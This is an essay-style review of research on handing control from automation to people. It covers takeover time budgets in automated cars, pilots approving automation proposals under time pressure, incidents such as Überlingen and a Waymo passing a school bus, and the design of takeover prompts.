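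The rule gives fast drivers an extra second because they may have reacted hastily. But this makes the time allowed drop abruptly just above three seconds. A driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 gets only 8.40. A carmaker would want to smooth out this drop, since no prediction is accurate to a tenth of a second.

The rule came closer than a fixed seven-second budget to the budgets participants said they preferred, reducing the average error by 13%. This is a weak test because the rule's buffers came from the same participants' preferences. Since most of them wanted more than seven seconds, a longer fixed budget might also have reduced the error. Nobody drove with an adaptive budget, so the experiment can't show whether one makes handovers safer.

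Liang's (2026) doctoral thesis built around the Delft experiment, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports that a driver's perceived spare capacity helps considerably in predicting takeover time, while extensive profiling of the driver adds little. Spare capacity is what the driver can manage minus what the situation demands. If the finding holds up, judging how hard a particular takeover is would improve a car's predictions more than storing its owner's age, mileage and driving style.

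In a related paper, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) trained machine-learning models to make such predictions, using 466 of the takeovers. A model that used only drivers' characteristics was wrong by about 1.0 second on average. Adding measures of spare capacity and situation awareness reduced the error to about 0.9 seconds. A five-second buffer can easily cover an average error of that size, but the average doesn't show how large the error is for the few drivers whose times the model predicts badly.

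A car could not have made these predictions in advance, because the drivers reported their spare capacity in a questionnaire after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. A real system would have to estimate spare capacity beforehand from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and perhaps heart rate. It would also have to account for people responding more slowly when they have more time. The Delft data can't show this effect because every takeover allowed seven seconds.

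A different proposal avoids a general formula. In the system described by Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, the car keeps a store of past takeovers. When it needs help, it looks for cases with a similar driver, activity and traffic, and reuses the time budget from the one that went best. Afterwards, if the handover went badly, it corrects the budget for future use:

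revised budget = reused budget + (observed takeover time − takeover time in the stored case)

The car might reuse a budget of eight seconds from a case in which the driver had taken three seconds. If this driver took 4.5 seconds, the new entry would have a budget of 9.5 seconds. An engineer can at least check where that number came from, which is difficult with most machine-learning models.

However, the design counts a short takeover time as good performance, so among similar cases it tends to copy the budget that suited a quick driver. If the store contains no similar case, the car allows only four seconds, even though these are the situations for which it has the least data. Mostafavi and co-authors are still validating the system.

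### Moving before understanding

A quick response can be a reflex. Liang and colleagues separated three moments in the Delft takeovers: when drivers pressed the button that switched the car to manual driving, when they first looked at the road, and when they made their first deliberate input with the wheel or pedals. They checked which information about the drivers helped predict each moment.

Situation awareness predicted how soon drivers pressed the button and took their first look. Drivers who had felt alert before the request, and who glanced at the road more often, reacted sooner. Adding spare capacity to the model made no significant difference. For the first deliberate input, spare capacity reduced the model's typical error by about 12% and situation awareness by about 6%, but situation awareness added nothing significant once the model included spare capacity. Drivers who felt that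 the task was too much for them took longer to begin controlling the car, however fast they had pressed the button.

These are correlations, partly based on what people later said about themselves, but they are a good reason not to treat hands on the wheel as evidence that the driver is ready. Even the first "deliberate" input is weak evidence that the driver understands the situation, because a startled driver who jerks the wheel by three degrees passes the usual threshold for one.

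In the British simulator study, people using a mobile phone often kept using it as they began to drive. They took over sooner as a result, but the Department for Transport report warns that they may not have understood what they needed to do. People reading a magazine put it down more easily. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after a request, and looked mainly at the road ahead and the speedometer. That may be enough when slowing down at roadworks, but a driver who swerves round the cones without checking for traffic behind could cause a crash.

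Asking drivers whether they feel ready may not help. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator study in which people using automation overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

### Differences between people

The evidence on whether age affects response time is mixed. In one experiment in the 2026 review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, compared with 3.61 for younger ones. Another experiment found no significant difference. Older people may compensate by being more careful, or those who volunteer for simulator experiments may be unusually fit.

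People also differ in how much time they feel they need. In the Delft data, men, older drivers and more impulsive drivers were more likely to say they had too little time. A car that adjusted the time it allowed to suit these preferences would make some drivers more comfortable, but not necessarily those who most needed the time.

A history of head injury may also affect how quickly people respond. Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes a study that compared ice hockey players who had had concussions or repeated blows to the head with people of about the same age who didn't play high-contact sports. In an hour-long simulator session, the hockey players took over successfully 81% of the time and the others 93%. The players were slower to take control and kept it for less time. They also had more difficulty answering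 questions about the traffic, including what would happen in the next few seconds.

The hockey players did no worse than the comparison group on cognitive tests and did not find the session more stressful, so neither an ordinary test nor their own impressions would have revealed the problem. However, each group had only 17 people (Thompson, 2026, *Self-Driving Cars Might Not Be Safe For Everyone, Study Says*). The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to head injury. Even the comparison group failed to take over about one time in fourteen.

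### Half an hour for a reactor crew

Nuclear regulators allow people far more time. Under the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), safety systems should start automatically in response to faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. German nuclear standards have a similar 30-minute rule. Operators may still step in sooner, but the designer can't rely on them to do so.

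The interval gives a trained crew time to read the alarms, work out what has failed, consult a procedure and check each other's conclusions. A driver usually has no colleague to check with. The interval also roughly matches the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's process operators spent in the control room before taking manual control.

The reasoning behind the 30 minutes also applies to cars. The designer decides how long people need to respond, including the slow ones, and then makes sure that the machine can operate safely without them for that long. The time has to be shorter for a car, because one that could keep itself safe for 30 minutes would hardly need a driver as its fallback. Regulation 157 applies the same reasoning with a ten-second wait, which the simulator results suggest is too short for some drivers.

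A crash in China in March 2025 shows how little time a driver can have without such a requirement. A Xiaomi SU7 struck a concrete barrier at roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province, and three people died. According to the timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, braking and steering. The car hit the barrier between two and four seconds after the warning, and its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

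The car had a Level 2 system, not a Level 3 one, so it did not have to provide any particular time budget. The timings come from the manufacturer. If they are right, the driver responded faster than most of the averages in the takeover research and still couldn't avoid the barrier. To give ten seconds' warning at that speed, the car would have had to recognise the roadworks more than 320 metres away.

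## Whether people choose well under time pressure

The driver of the Xiaomi car responded in about a second but had hardly any options left. Other people have enough time and still choose badly. A driver may take over with time to spare and then swerve into a lane where somebody is overtaking, or a passenger may answer a prompt immediately without understanding it.

The quality of a choice is harder to measure than response time because it requires a standard for the right choice. Experimenters who study consent plant mistakes in the machine's proposals and count how many of those mistakes people reject. Those who study takeovers mostly score how drivers handle the car, such as how hard they brake and how close they come to a collision. After a real incident, investigators can compare a person's answer with video of what was there. All of these standards are incomplete. Someone who rejects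 every proposal gets a perfect score for catching planted mistakes, and a driver who steers smoothly into the wrong lane can still score well on handling.

### Thirty pilots and eight flawed descents

Olson and Sarter tested management by consent with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while air traffic control sent clearances (instructions to fly a certain route, height or speed). The automation proposed how to carry out each clearance, and the pilot could allow or refuse the proposal. Each descent contained a different hidden conflict. To respond correctly, the pilot had to notice the conflict and either refuse the proposal or step in.

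In *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself is wrong, from implementation conflicts, in which the clearance is fine but the machine carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. The table gives an example of each. The impossible descent and the runway change come from their research, and the other three examples are invented.

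| Conflict | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The clearance breaks a rule or another constraint on the flight | An instruction to fly faster than the speed limit at that height |
| Goal: impossible | The aircraft can't do it from where it is | An instruction to descend to a height above the aircraft |
| Implementation: too little | The machine does less than the pilot expects | It loads the new route but not the new speed |
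| Implementation: too much | The machine does more than the pilot expects | It changes the runway and also deletes the height restrictions |
| Implementation: otherwise | The machine does the task in an unwanted way | It reaches the right height but starts down far too late |

The pilots often missed the conflicts and so let the automation go ahead, especially when short of time. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

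Olson (1999) reports that trust mattered too, in a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*. Pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, which makes sense because they had less reason to question a clearance. Low trust in the automation also went with poor detection, which is odd because a suspicious pilot ought to check more carefully. My guess is that pilots who distrust the automation may use it less and so know less about how it behaves.

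These results are strong evidence against the idea that a pilot's agreement makes a change safe. The participants were qualified on the aircraft and were asked to judge the proposals. Airline pilots in service rarely receive a flawed clearance, so they have even less reason to expect one than the participants did.

However, the results don't show that the automation should have acted alone. Every descent contained a conflict, so the automation would have gone wrong every time without a pilot, and each conflict a pilot caught was an improvement. An experiment like this measures how often people accept bad proposals, but we would also need to know how often they reject good ones to tell whether asking them is worthwhile.

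### Why pilots miss a machine that does too much

Pilots of older aircraft kept scanning all their instruments. According to research that Olson reviews, pilots in highly automated cockpits instead check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This is efficient, but it can miss changes they don't expect.

The pilot goes through the expected changes one by one and checks whether the machine has made each of them. If the machine has done too little, an expected change is missing and the pilot notices. If it has made all the expected changes and others as well, every check succeeds, and the pilot has no reason to look for the extra changes.

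A pilot would have to compare the whole flight plan before and after a runway change, for example, to catch the heights that the 757's computer deletes. This is difficult because the flight management computer can show only a small part of its data at once, so the pilot has to realise that a piece of information matters and remember which page it is on. In one simulator experiment, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that would have revealed an error still missed it, which Olson blames on a cluttered display of similar-looking numbers.

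The same thing could happen in a car. An occupant who agrees to leave the motorway early will probably check that the car takes the exit. But if the car also cancels a planned charging stop on the old route, and the prompt mentioned only the exit, the occupant has not agreed to the cancellation and may not find out about it until the battery is low.

People are also more likely to miss an effect that comes long after the decision. Navigation data that a pilot enters before taxiing may not affect the flight until many hours later. By then the pilot may have forgotten what to expect, or a relief crew that didn't enter the data may be monitoring the system.

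### What hurry does to a decision

Olson summarises Edland and Svenson's review of research on decisions under time pressure. As time gets shorter, people use less information or use it more superficially. They give more weight to the sources they consider most important. They tend to stick to one strategy, and their decisions get worse overall.

Giving more weight to the most important information is sensible, and may be enough in a familiar emergency. But it is a poor way to find a conflict, whether planted or real, because the sign that something is wrong is often in a detail that looks unimportant. A pilot in a hurry will check that the aircraft is going to the right runway before checking a height restriction that applies thirty miles earlier.

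Designers can save time by making consent easier to give, but this may also reduce understanding. When air traffic control sends a clearance digitally, an automated system can load it into the flight computer and the autopilot's controls, so the pilot doesn't have to enter any numbers. In the 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, pilots who used such a system knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice the error in a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them.

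When the aircraft climbed, these pilots were slow to intervene or tried to solve the wrong problem. Some began troubleshooting the autopilot because they thought it was faulty, although it was following the clearance. Typing in the height by hand would have taken a few seconds, but it might also have made them compare it with the altimeter. Any one-tap confirmation has this problem, because people may know less about the situation when answering takes less effort.

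Airlines often have one pilot confirm what the other has entered, but research cited by Olson found that this catches relatively few errors because both pilots have much the same picture of the aircraft and its surroundings. Two pilots who each missed 40% of errors would together miss 16% if their misses were independent, but 40% if they missed the same ones. A controller or dispatcher on the ground would be a more useful check because they work from different information, but consulting one takes time that a crew may not have.

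More time doesn't help people who can't judge the proposal. In another study Olson cites, a computer suggested flight plan changes to pilots, who often followed risky suggestions when the computer hadn't accounted for where a storm was heading. Its reasoning was too complex for them to check. Olson expects people in that position either to accept whatever the machine proposes or to interfere when it is right.

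### Attention that narrows at the wrong moment

High workload makes people concentrate on a few conspicuous things and ignore the rest, a problem known as cognitive tunnelling. Olson thinks it may help to explain why an Eastern Airlines jet crashed in the Everglades in 1972. The crew were preoccupied with a burned-out indicator light for the landing gear and didn't notice that the aircraft was gradually descending, although they had time to.

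A disagreement with the machine can have the same effect. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which a conflict over authority led the operator to persist with a course of action and narrow their attention. This matters for any design that relies on people to overrule the machine, because people may be least able to reassess the situation when they disagree with the machine, which is when reassessing it would be most valuable.

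Questions also tend to come when people are already busy. Cockpit automation has generally reduced workload during the cruise, when it was already low, and increased it during departure and arrival, when it was already high. Near an airport, controllers often change routes and altitudes, and the crew has to work out each change and enter it. An automated car would probably have a similar problem, because it is most likely to need help in places that are also demanding for the person it asks, such as roadworks in heavy traffic.

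People usually perform best under a moderate workload, but a Level 3 driver may go from too little to too much within seconds, such as when the dashboard beeps for a closed lane after an hour with nothing to do.

### What drivers do after taking over

Research on drivers has found a similar trade-off between speed and quality. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds to take over driving. With less time, drivers decided sooner but generally less well. The review by Liang and colleagues cites later studies in which drivers with little time tended to overreact, particularly those who were sensitive to risk, while drivers with more time took over more steadily and had fewer accidents. Some of these studies also found that drivers take about the same time to put their hands on the wheel whatever the situation, so doing it quickly doesn't show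 that they have decided what to do.

The right manoeuvre may also change while the driver decides what to do. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h asks for help seven seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle, and keeps its speed. An ordinary lane change takes 3.5 seconds, and hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 48 metres.

| Driver's first input | Distance left | Lane change | Hard braking |
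|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 111 m | Finishes with 14 m to spare | Stops with 63 m to spare |
| After 5 seconds | 56 m | Doesn't finish in time | Stops with 7 m to spare |
| After 5.5 seconds | 42 m | Doesn't finish in time | Hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h |

After three seconds, changing lanes is probably better if the next lane is clear, because a car that stops dead on a motorway may be hit from behind. After five seconds, the driver has to brake. A driver who decides early to change lanes but then hesitates may still change lanes when it is too late to do so. Pilots face a similar decision about whether to abort a take-off, but they have a speed worked out beforehand to settle it.

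Most takeover experiments don't test this kind of choice. In the 2025 experiment at Delft, Liang and colleagues scored each response by the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time the car ever had left before it would hit something at its current speed. Everyone had to make the same lane change, so these measures describe how well drivers carried out a manoeuvre the experimenters had chosen. The measures can also conflict, since a driver who brakes hard straight away keeps a safe distance but scores badly for deceleration, even if braking was wise. A driver who changes lanes smoothly without checking for traffic behind can score well on all three if the lane happens to be clear. This is plausible, because people in the British simulator study from the same year rarely checked their mirrors after a request.

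A better test would give drivers situations that call for different responses. In some the next lane would be free, in others a car would be approaching in it, and in a few the best response would be to do nothing. Experimenters could then count wrong manoeuvres separately from clumsy ones. This would show whether a longer time budget makes people choose better or only drive more smoothly, which the usual measures can't distinguish.

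### Orders to climb or descend

Airliners' collision-avoidance systems leave pilots little choice. When two aircraft get too close, each aircraft's system tells its crew to climb or descend, and the crew only has to comply. Even so, pilots sometimes respond late or don't follow the command exactly, which reduces the protection. A pilot may have a good reason to hesitate, such as being able to see the other aircraft, but the system calculates its commands for a prompt response.

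The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002 shows how badly a choice made under time pressure can turn out. A controller noticed late that two aircraft were converging and told the crew of one, a Tupolev airliner, to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system ordered the crew to climb, but they kept descending as the controller had told them. The other aircraft, a cargo jet, also descended because its crew followed their own system's order. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

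The Tupolev's crew reacted promptly, but they had only seconds to decide which of two contradictory instructions to believe, and the controller did not know what instructions the collision-avoidance systems had issued. A person who must choose between authorities needs to have learned well before the emergency which one takes priority. The choice was much simpler for the two systems because they coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

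### A wrong answer about a school bus

People can give a bad answer even without time pressure. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a vehicle that stopped correctly, then moved again because of a person's answer.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

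A Waymo asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

By ordinary standards this was an easy question. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the car was stopped, so waiting a little longer would have done almost no harm. The preliminary account doesn't establish why the assistant got it wrong. The cause could have been a poor view of the bus, pressure to answer quickly, misreading the question, or seeing other cars drive past. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

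In the January incident, the car would have acted correctly if it had never asked, or if it had treated the answer as one piece of evidence. But this doesn't show that Waymo's software should have handled school buses alone. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had already counted at least 19 illegal passes by the company's cars since the start of the school year. The incident also came after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025.

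How much a "No" should count depends on what the car already has reason to believe. Suppose the car estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 95% of buses without them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the signals are active despite a "No" is

P(active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

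With these invented numbers, there is almost a one-in-three chance that children are getting on the bus, even though the assistant is quite reliable. If illegally passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one, the car should go only when this probability is below about 1%. A single answer would be enough only if assistants wrongly said "No" for fewer than about one in 950 active buses.

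So the car should have waited. It could have asked a second assistant or stayed stopped until the stop arms folded. If the car had initially estimated that active signals were unlikely, the same "No" could reasonably have been enough for it to proceed. A designer who lets any answer override the car's estimate discards the information that made the car stop.

### When experience makes quick choices good

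People often choose well in a hurry. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a familiar kind, which brought a suitable action to mind, and they imagined how that action would turn out. If they saw no serious problem, they went ahead. This takes far less time than weighing alternatives, and an expert's first idea is often good enough.

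Klein's account comes largely from experts' own descriptions of what they did, and people don't always know how they reached a decision. Still, he and Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of intuition, agreed in 2009 on when to trust intuitive judgements. The surroundings must contain regular cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

A fire commander meets both conditions more fully than someone in an automated car. Fires follow physical regularities, and the commander soon finds out whether a decision worked. The occupant of a Level 3 car may get a takeover request at roadworks only a few times a year. Years of driving by hand can still help the occupant make ordinary braking decisions, but they don't help in predicting what the automation will do next.

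This also helps to reconcile the findings on Klein's fire commanders and Olson and Sarter's pilots. The commanders could see smoke, flames and a sagging roof, while the pilots saw a display on which everything seemed normal and had to predict what the automation would do with a clearance. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts partly to poor system feedback and partly to pilots' difficulty in making such predictions. Experts rely on recognising cues, so their expertise helps little when the display doesn't show them.

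Pilots' performance doesn't improve steadily with experience. In the 1999 simulator study, pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but hadn't yet gained enough experience in service to make up for it. If so, airlines should worry more about pilots a year or two after training than about newly trained ones. Car drivers usually have no initial training in the automation.

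People may also fail to think of something they know when it matters, which researchers call the problem of inert knowledge. A pilot who has learned to program a holding pattern may be unable to do it in flight, especially if they rarely need to. An explanation in the owner's manual is therefore unlikely to help much with a mode change that happens once a year. Olson proposes that pilots practise on desktop computers, using scenarios that show where the automation does something other than what people intend, since full simulators are expensive and crews get little time in them. He reports no trial of the idea.

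Automation can also help people choose well. Some of the research Olson reviews found that pilots watching an automatic approach detected failures better when the automation reduced their workload without hiding what the system was doing. Other work suggests that pilots who are free from the details of flying stay more aware of the route and its hazards. Similarly, a car's occupant might be a good judge of whether to avoid a town centre but unable to tell whether the car has correctly detected a cyclist. The occupant also usually has more time to decide about the route.

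### When a person's answer improves on the machine's

Whether a person should approve a machine's proposals depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on how well the person checks. Suppose that rejecting a bad proposal prevents the harm and that rejecting a good one causes some inconvenience. Asking then does better than acting alone if

q × d × H > (1 − q) × f × K + c

- q is the probability that the machine's proposal is wrong.
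- d is the probability that the person rejects a wrong proposal.
- f is the probability that the person rejects a good one.
- H is the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal, and K is the cost of turning down a good one.
- c is the cost of asking, including the delay.

In a 2016 simulator experiment by Walch and colleagues, a car proposed ways around a broken-down vehicle. Participants accepted an unlawful proposal in 15% of trials and failed to accept a lawful one in 7%, so d is about 0.85 and f about 0.07. If a wrong manoeuvre is as bad as a needless refusal (H = K) and asking has no drawbacks of its own, asking is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than 7.6% of the time. If a wrong manoeuvre is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

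The 7% may overstate people's mistakes, since some participants may have preferred to drive. They also had 18 seconds and knew that some proposals would be unlawful. If time pressure reduced d to 0.5 and left f unchanged, the thresholds would rise to 12.3% and 1.4%. Time pressure would probably raise f as well, which would push the thresholds higher.

A change in the software's error rate can therefore change whether it should ask a person. If wrongly accepting a proposal and wrongly rejecting one were equally harmful, the participants would improve on software that is wrong 8% of the time. If an update reduced that to 4%, the same people, checking just as carefully, would reject more good proposals than bad ones. A carmaker that improves its software should reconsider which questions it asks. It should also estimate H carefully, because a rare error that kills somebody can justify asking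 a person even when the software is nearly always right.

Asking a person is most likely to help when they can observe something the machine can't, have met the situation often enough to recognise it, and can safely say no. A driver who sees a police officer waving traffic through a red light meets all three conditions. A pilot approving a clearance whose side effects are shown on another page of the computer meets hardly any, and having less time makes the problem worse.

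Few experiments directly compare people's choices with a machine's under time pressure. Olson and Sarter's experiment included no descents in which the automation was right, and the Delft study did not compare its drivers with an automated one. Inagaki and his colleagues did compare warnings with automatic action, but their computer never made a mistake, and Inagaki's comparison of pilots with computers during take-off was mainly a calculation. A direct test would present the same situations, at several time limits, to a person alone, to a fallible machine alone, and to that machine with a person's approval. It would also need enough cases in which the machine is right, because those are most of what a real system would ask about.

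## How the design of the prompt affects the answer

A better prompt can save most of the time people lose by not noticing a request. It helps less when they notice the request but don't understand it, and it can't restore the seconds lost when the machine detects a problem late. A clearer warning would hardly have helped the driver of the Xiaomi car, for example.

From the prompt, a person has to learn that the car needs to change mode, why, by when, what the options are, and what will happen without an answer. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h detects roadworks a kilometre ahead, which gives it 36 seconds. It can wait 20 seconds for the driver, then brake at 4 metres per second squared, and still stop about 350 metres before the cones. Here are two invented prompts for this situation:

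| Part of the prompt | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A yellow symbol on the dashboard | Seat vibration and a tone, stronger after four seconds |
| Request | "Automation limited. Continue?" | "Take over driving" |
| Reason | None | "Roadworks in 1 km, lane closed" |
| Deadline | None | A countdown from 20 seconds |
| Options | "OK", already highlighted, and "Cancel" | Hold the wheel and press both of its buttons to drive, or tap "Stop on the shoulder" |
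| No answer | No information | "Otherwise the car will stop on the shoulder" |
| Afterwards | The symbol disappears | "You are driving" or "The car is stopping" |

A driver reading a book probably won't see a yellow symbol but will feel the seat vibrate. The message "Automation limited" could refer to a dirty camera or to failed steering, and "Continue?" doesn't make clear whether the driver or the car should continue. A driver could press "OK" expecting the car to keep driving, while the software treats the press as agreement to take over. A better design requires both hands on the wheel to take over, so a driver can't do it by tapping a screen without looking up.

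When a car asks its driver to take over before roadworks, the prompt should offer only options that are possible, including a stop for a driver who doesn't feel fit to drive. A "Cancel" button makes no sense, because nobody in the car can cancel the roadworks. A countdown lets drivers judge whether they have time to put down a hot drink. If the prompt says that the car will stop unless the driver takes over, some drivers may let it stop so they can keep reading, and a motorway shoulder is a dangerous place to do that. But a driver who doesn't expect the car to stop may grab the wheel in alarm as it begins to brake.

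The good version is also a lot to read in a hurry, so the request should come first and in the largest text, with the rest for drivers who have time to read it.

### Light, vibration, sound and speech

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) describes three test-track experiments for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. In the first, 25 people sat at the wheel of a prototype Level 2 car and did tasks such as writing emails and looking up web pages. The car occasionally alerted them to take control, with either a light alone or a light and a vibrating seat.

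Drivers regained control after 4.8 seconds on average with a warning light alone and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 100 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds. Drivers took 2.9 seconds to respond to a red light and 6.3 seconds to a yellow one, which some of them missed. When the seat vibrated, however, they responded to the milder yellow alert as quickly as to the urgent red one, so the main problem with the yellow light was probably that drivers didn't notice it.

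In the second experiment, with 56 people, the car sometimes drifted out of its lane. The experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 people to take control when they got no alert, but only one of 54 when they got a light and a vibration. The participants knew that alerts would come, though, and those in the first experiment got 18 in 90 minutes. A driver who hasn't felt the seat vibrate for months might need a moment to remember what it means.

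Newer work also supports combining signals. In the preprint *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) tested 40 people in a simulator. Their car approached a construction zone at 60 mph, and they had roughly four to seven seconds to brake and steer into a neighbouring lane. The request was a picture, a vibration in the seat, or both. People reacted fastest when they got both, whatever the message. Half wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise to imitate hearing loss, which made no significant difference. People who have lived with hearing loss for years may respond differently, but the result suggests a takeover request can work without sound.

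Sound is still worth adding for drivers who can hear it, because they can notice it wherever they are looking. Chu and colleagues cite an experiment that compared all seven combinations of visual, audible and tactile signals, in which people responded fastest to all three together. They also warn that drivers may switch off alarms they find annoying.

Speech can give a reason to someone who isn't looking at the display, but it is slow. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "Roadworks ahead, your lane is closed, please take over" lasts 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 100 metres. The driver doesn't hear what to do until the last second, so the car should start with "Take over". Speech and pictures can also support each other. One version of the request to drone controllers in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) highlights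 each icon when the voice first mentions it, which should help the controller find it on a crowded screen.

Urgent requests would be harder to recognise if every message used every channel. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrations that keep drivers informed about the road, recommends using a single channel for such information because takeover requests usually combine several. Drivers are then less likely to mistake an update for a request to take over.

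Most researchers have looked for one request that suits everybody, and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) criticises this approach. A driver who listens to music through headphones may well want a stronger vibration. But a carmaker that lets drivers adjust the vibration should set a minimum strength, or some drivers will turn it down until they no longer notice it.

### Giving notice in stages

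A car can predict a motorway exit long before it has to hand over, and researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice for such cases, or about 1.7 km at 100 km/h. *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) notes, however, that drivers with so much time may misjudge how urgent the request is and take over in a risky way.

The Penn State study *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage takeover request with 32 people in a driving simulator. The system first informed them that a takeover was coming, then warned them, and then commanded them to take over. The researchers compared this with a single-stage request, and delivered the requests through speech, moving images or both. They measured how people took over, their situation awareness beforehand, and how well they controlled the car afterwards, and asked for their opinions.

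With the staged request, people looked at the road and took over sooner, spent less time preparing, and were more aware of the situation. They also trusted the system more and found the task less demanding. The benefits were greatest for women and for people who didn't begin to take over until the command. The 2023 paper, which appears to describe the same experiment, identified eight strategies among the drivers. Drivers given staged requests were less likely to keep switching between the road and what they had been doing.

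Each driver took over at 12 exits, so they soon learned what the stages meant. Exits are routine, so people would also get that practice in ordinary driving, though over weeks. Staged requests therefore seem a good choice for exits.

Takeover times alone can be a misleading way to compare prompts. In the third experiment by Blanco and colleagues, 25 people could use a tablet while a prototype simulated Level 3 driving. One alert had four stages: a tone with a message to prepare and a countdown, a spoken request, an orange display, and a red display with braking. People took 17.0 seconds on average to regain control with this alert, compared with 2.3 seconds with one that went straight to the red display and braking. They took longer with the staged alert because the first message told them to prepare, and they had also seen a video of all four stages. Everyone took over before the orange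 display appeared.

Staged prompts do harm when the system reaches its limit suddenly. Suppose a car detects an obstacle seven seconds ahead and divides the time equally among information, warning and command. A driver who waits for the command has 2.3 seconds left. People in the test-track experiment took that long on average just to regain control, so the driver would have no time to steer round the obstacle. The car should start with the command and brake while it waits for the driver to respond.

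Roadworks can be either kind of limit, depending on whether the car's map includes them. When the car has only an unconfirmed report, it could say "Possible roadworks in 3 km" and give the command once its sensors confirm them. Some of these notices will be false alarms, which is a bigger problem when the notices are frequent.

### Whether explanations help

Drivers look for the reason for a takeover request even when the car doesn't give one. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put eight Dutch driving assessors in the back of a car in real traffic jams. The assessors had a dummy steering wheel and screens in place of the windscreen and mirrors. They were under the impression that the car was driving itself, but a hidden professional was driving. They received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests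 and thought aloud as they responded.

Several drivers were puzzled when they saw no reason to take over. One thought the car had reacted to a motorcyclist, and another blamed traffic lights. A third wondered, "What am I doing wrong?" The experimenters could trigger requests at random, so sometimes there was no reason to find. A driver who gets such a request may spend the first seconds searching for a hazard that doesn't exist.

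The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to identify themes in the transcripts, and checked the quotations against the recordings. Eight assessors can't represent ordinary drivers, who may be less curious about the cause. But if experts who train driving examiners can't work out why the car is prompting them to drive, other people probably can't either.

An explanation takes time to absorb. In the preprint by Chu and colleagues, each prompt combined a picture with a seat vibration, in one of three versions. The plain version showed a red circle and vibrated the middle of the seat. The instruction showed an arrow towards the safer lane, with a vibration in the same direction. The informative version showed a car approaching from behind on the left or right, with a vibration moving along that side of the seat.

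People reacted fastest to the plain version. When picture and vibration came together, the plain version also produced the most abrupt driving and the informative one the smoothest, measured by the largest combined acceleration after the takeover:

a_max = max √(a_forward² + a_sideways²)

Here a_forward is the acceleration or braking along the road and a_sideways is the acceleration from steering. Drivers who react later usually have to brake or steer harder. The drivers who got the informative version reacted later but still drove more smoothly, probably because they knew where the other car was.

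The evidence is less clear on whether a car should tell drivers what is happening or what to do. Chu and colleagues cite one experiment with 24 people who responded slightly faster to instructions and another with 21 who responded slightly faster to information, but both differences were only marginally significant. An instruction saves the driver a decision, but it has to be correct. The arrows in the 2026 experiment pointed to the safer lane, and drivers who had learned to follow such arrows might also follow one into an occupied lane. If a car can identify the right lane reliably enough to instruct the driver, it might be better for the car to change lanes itself.

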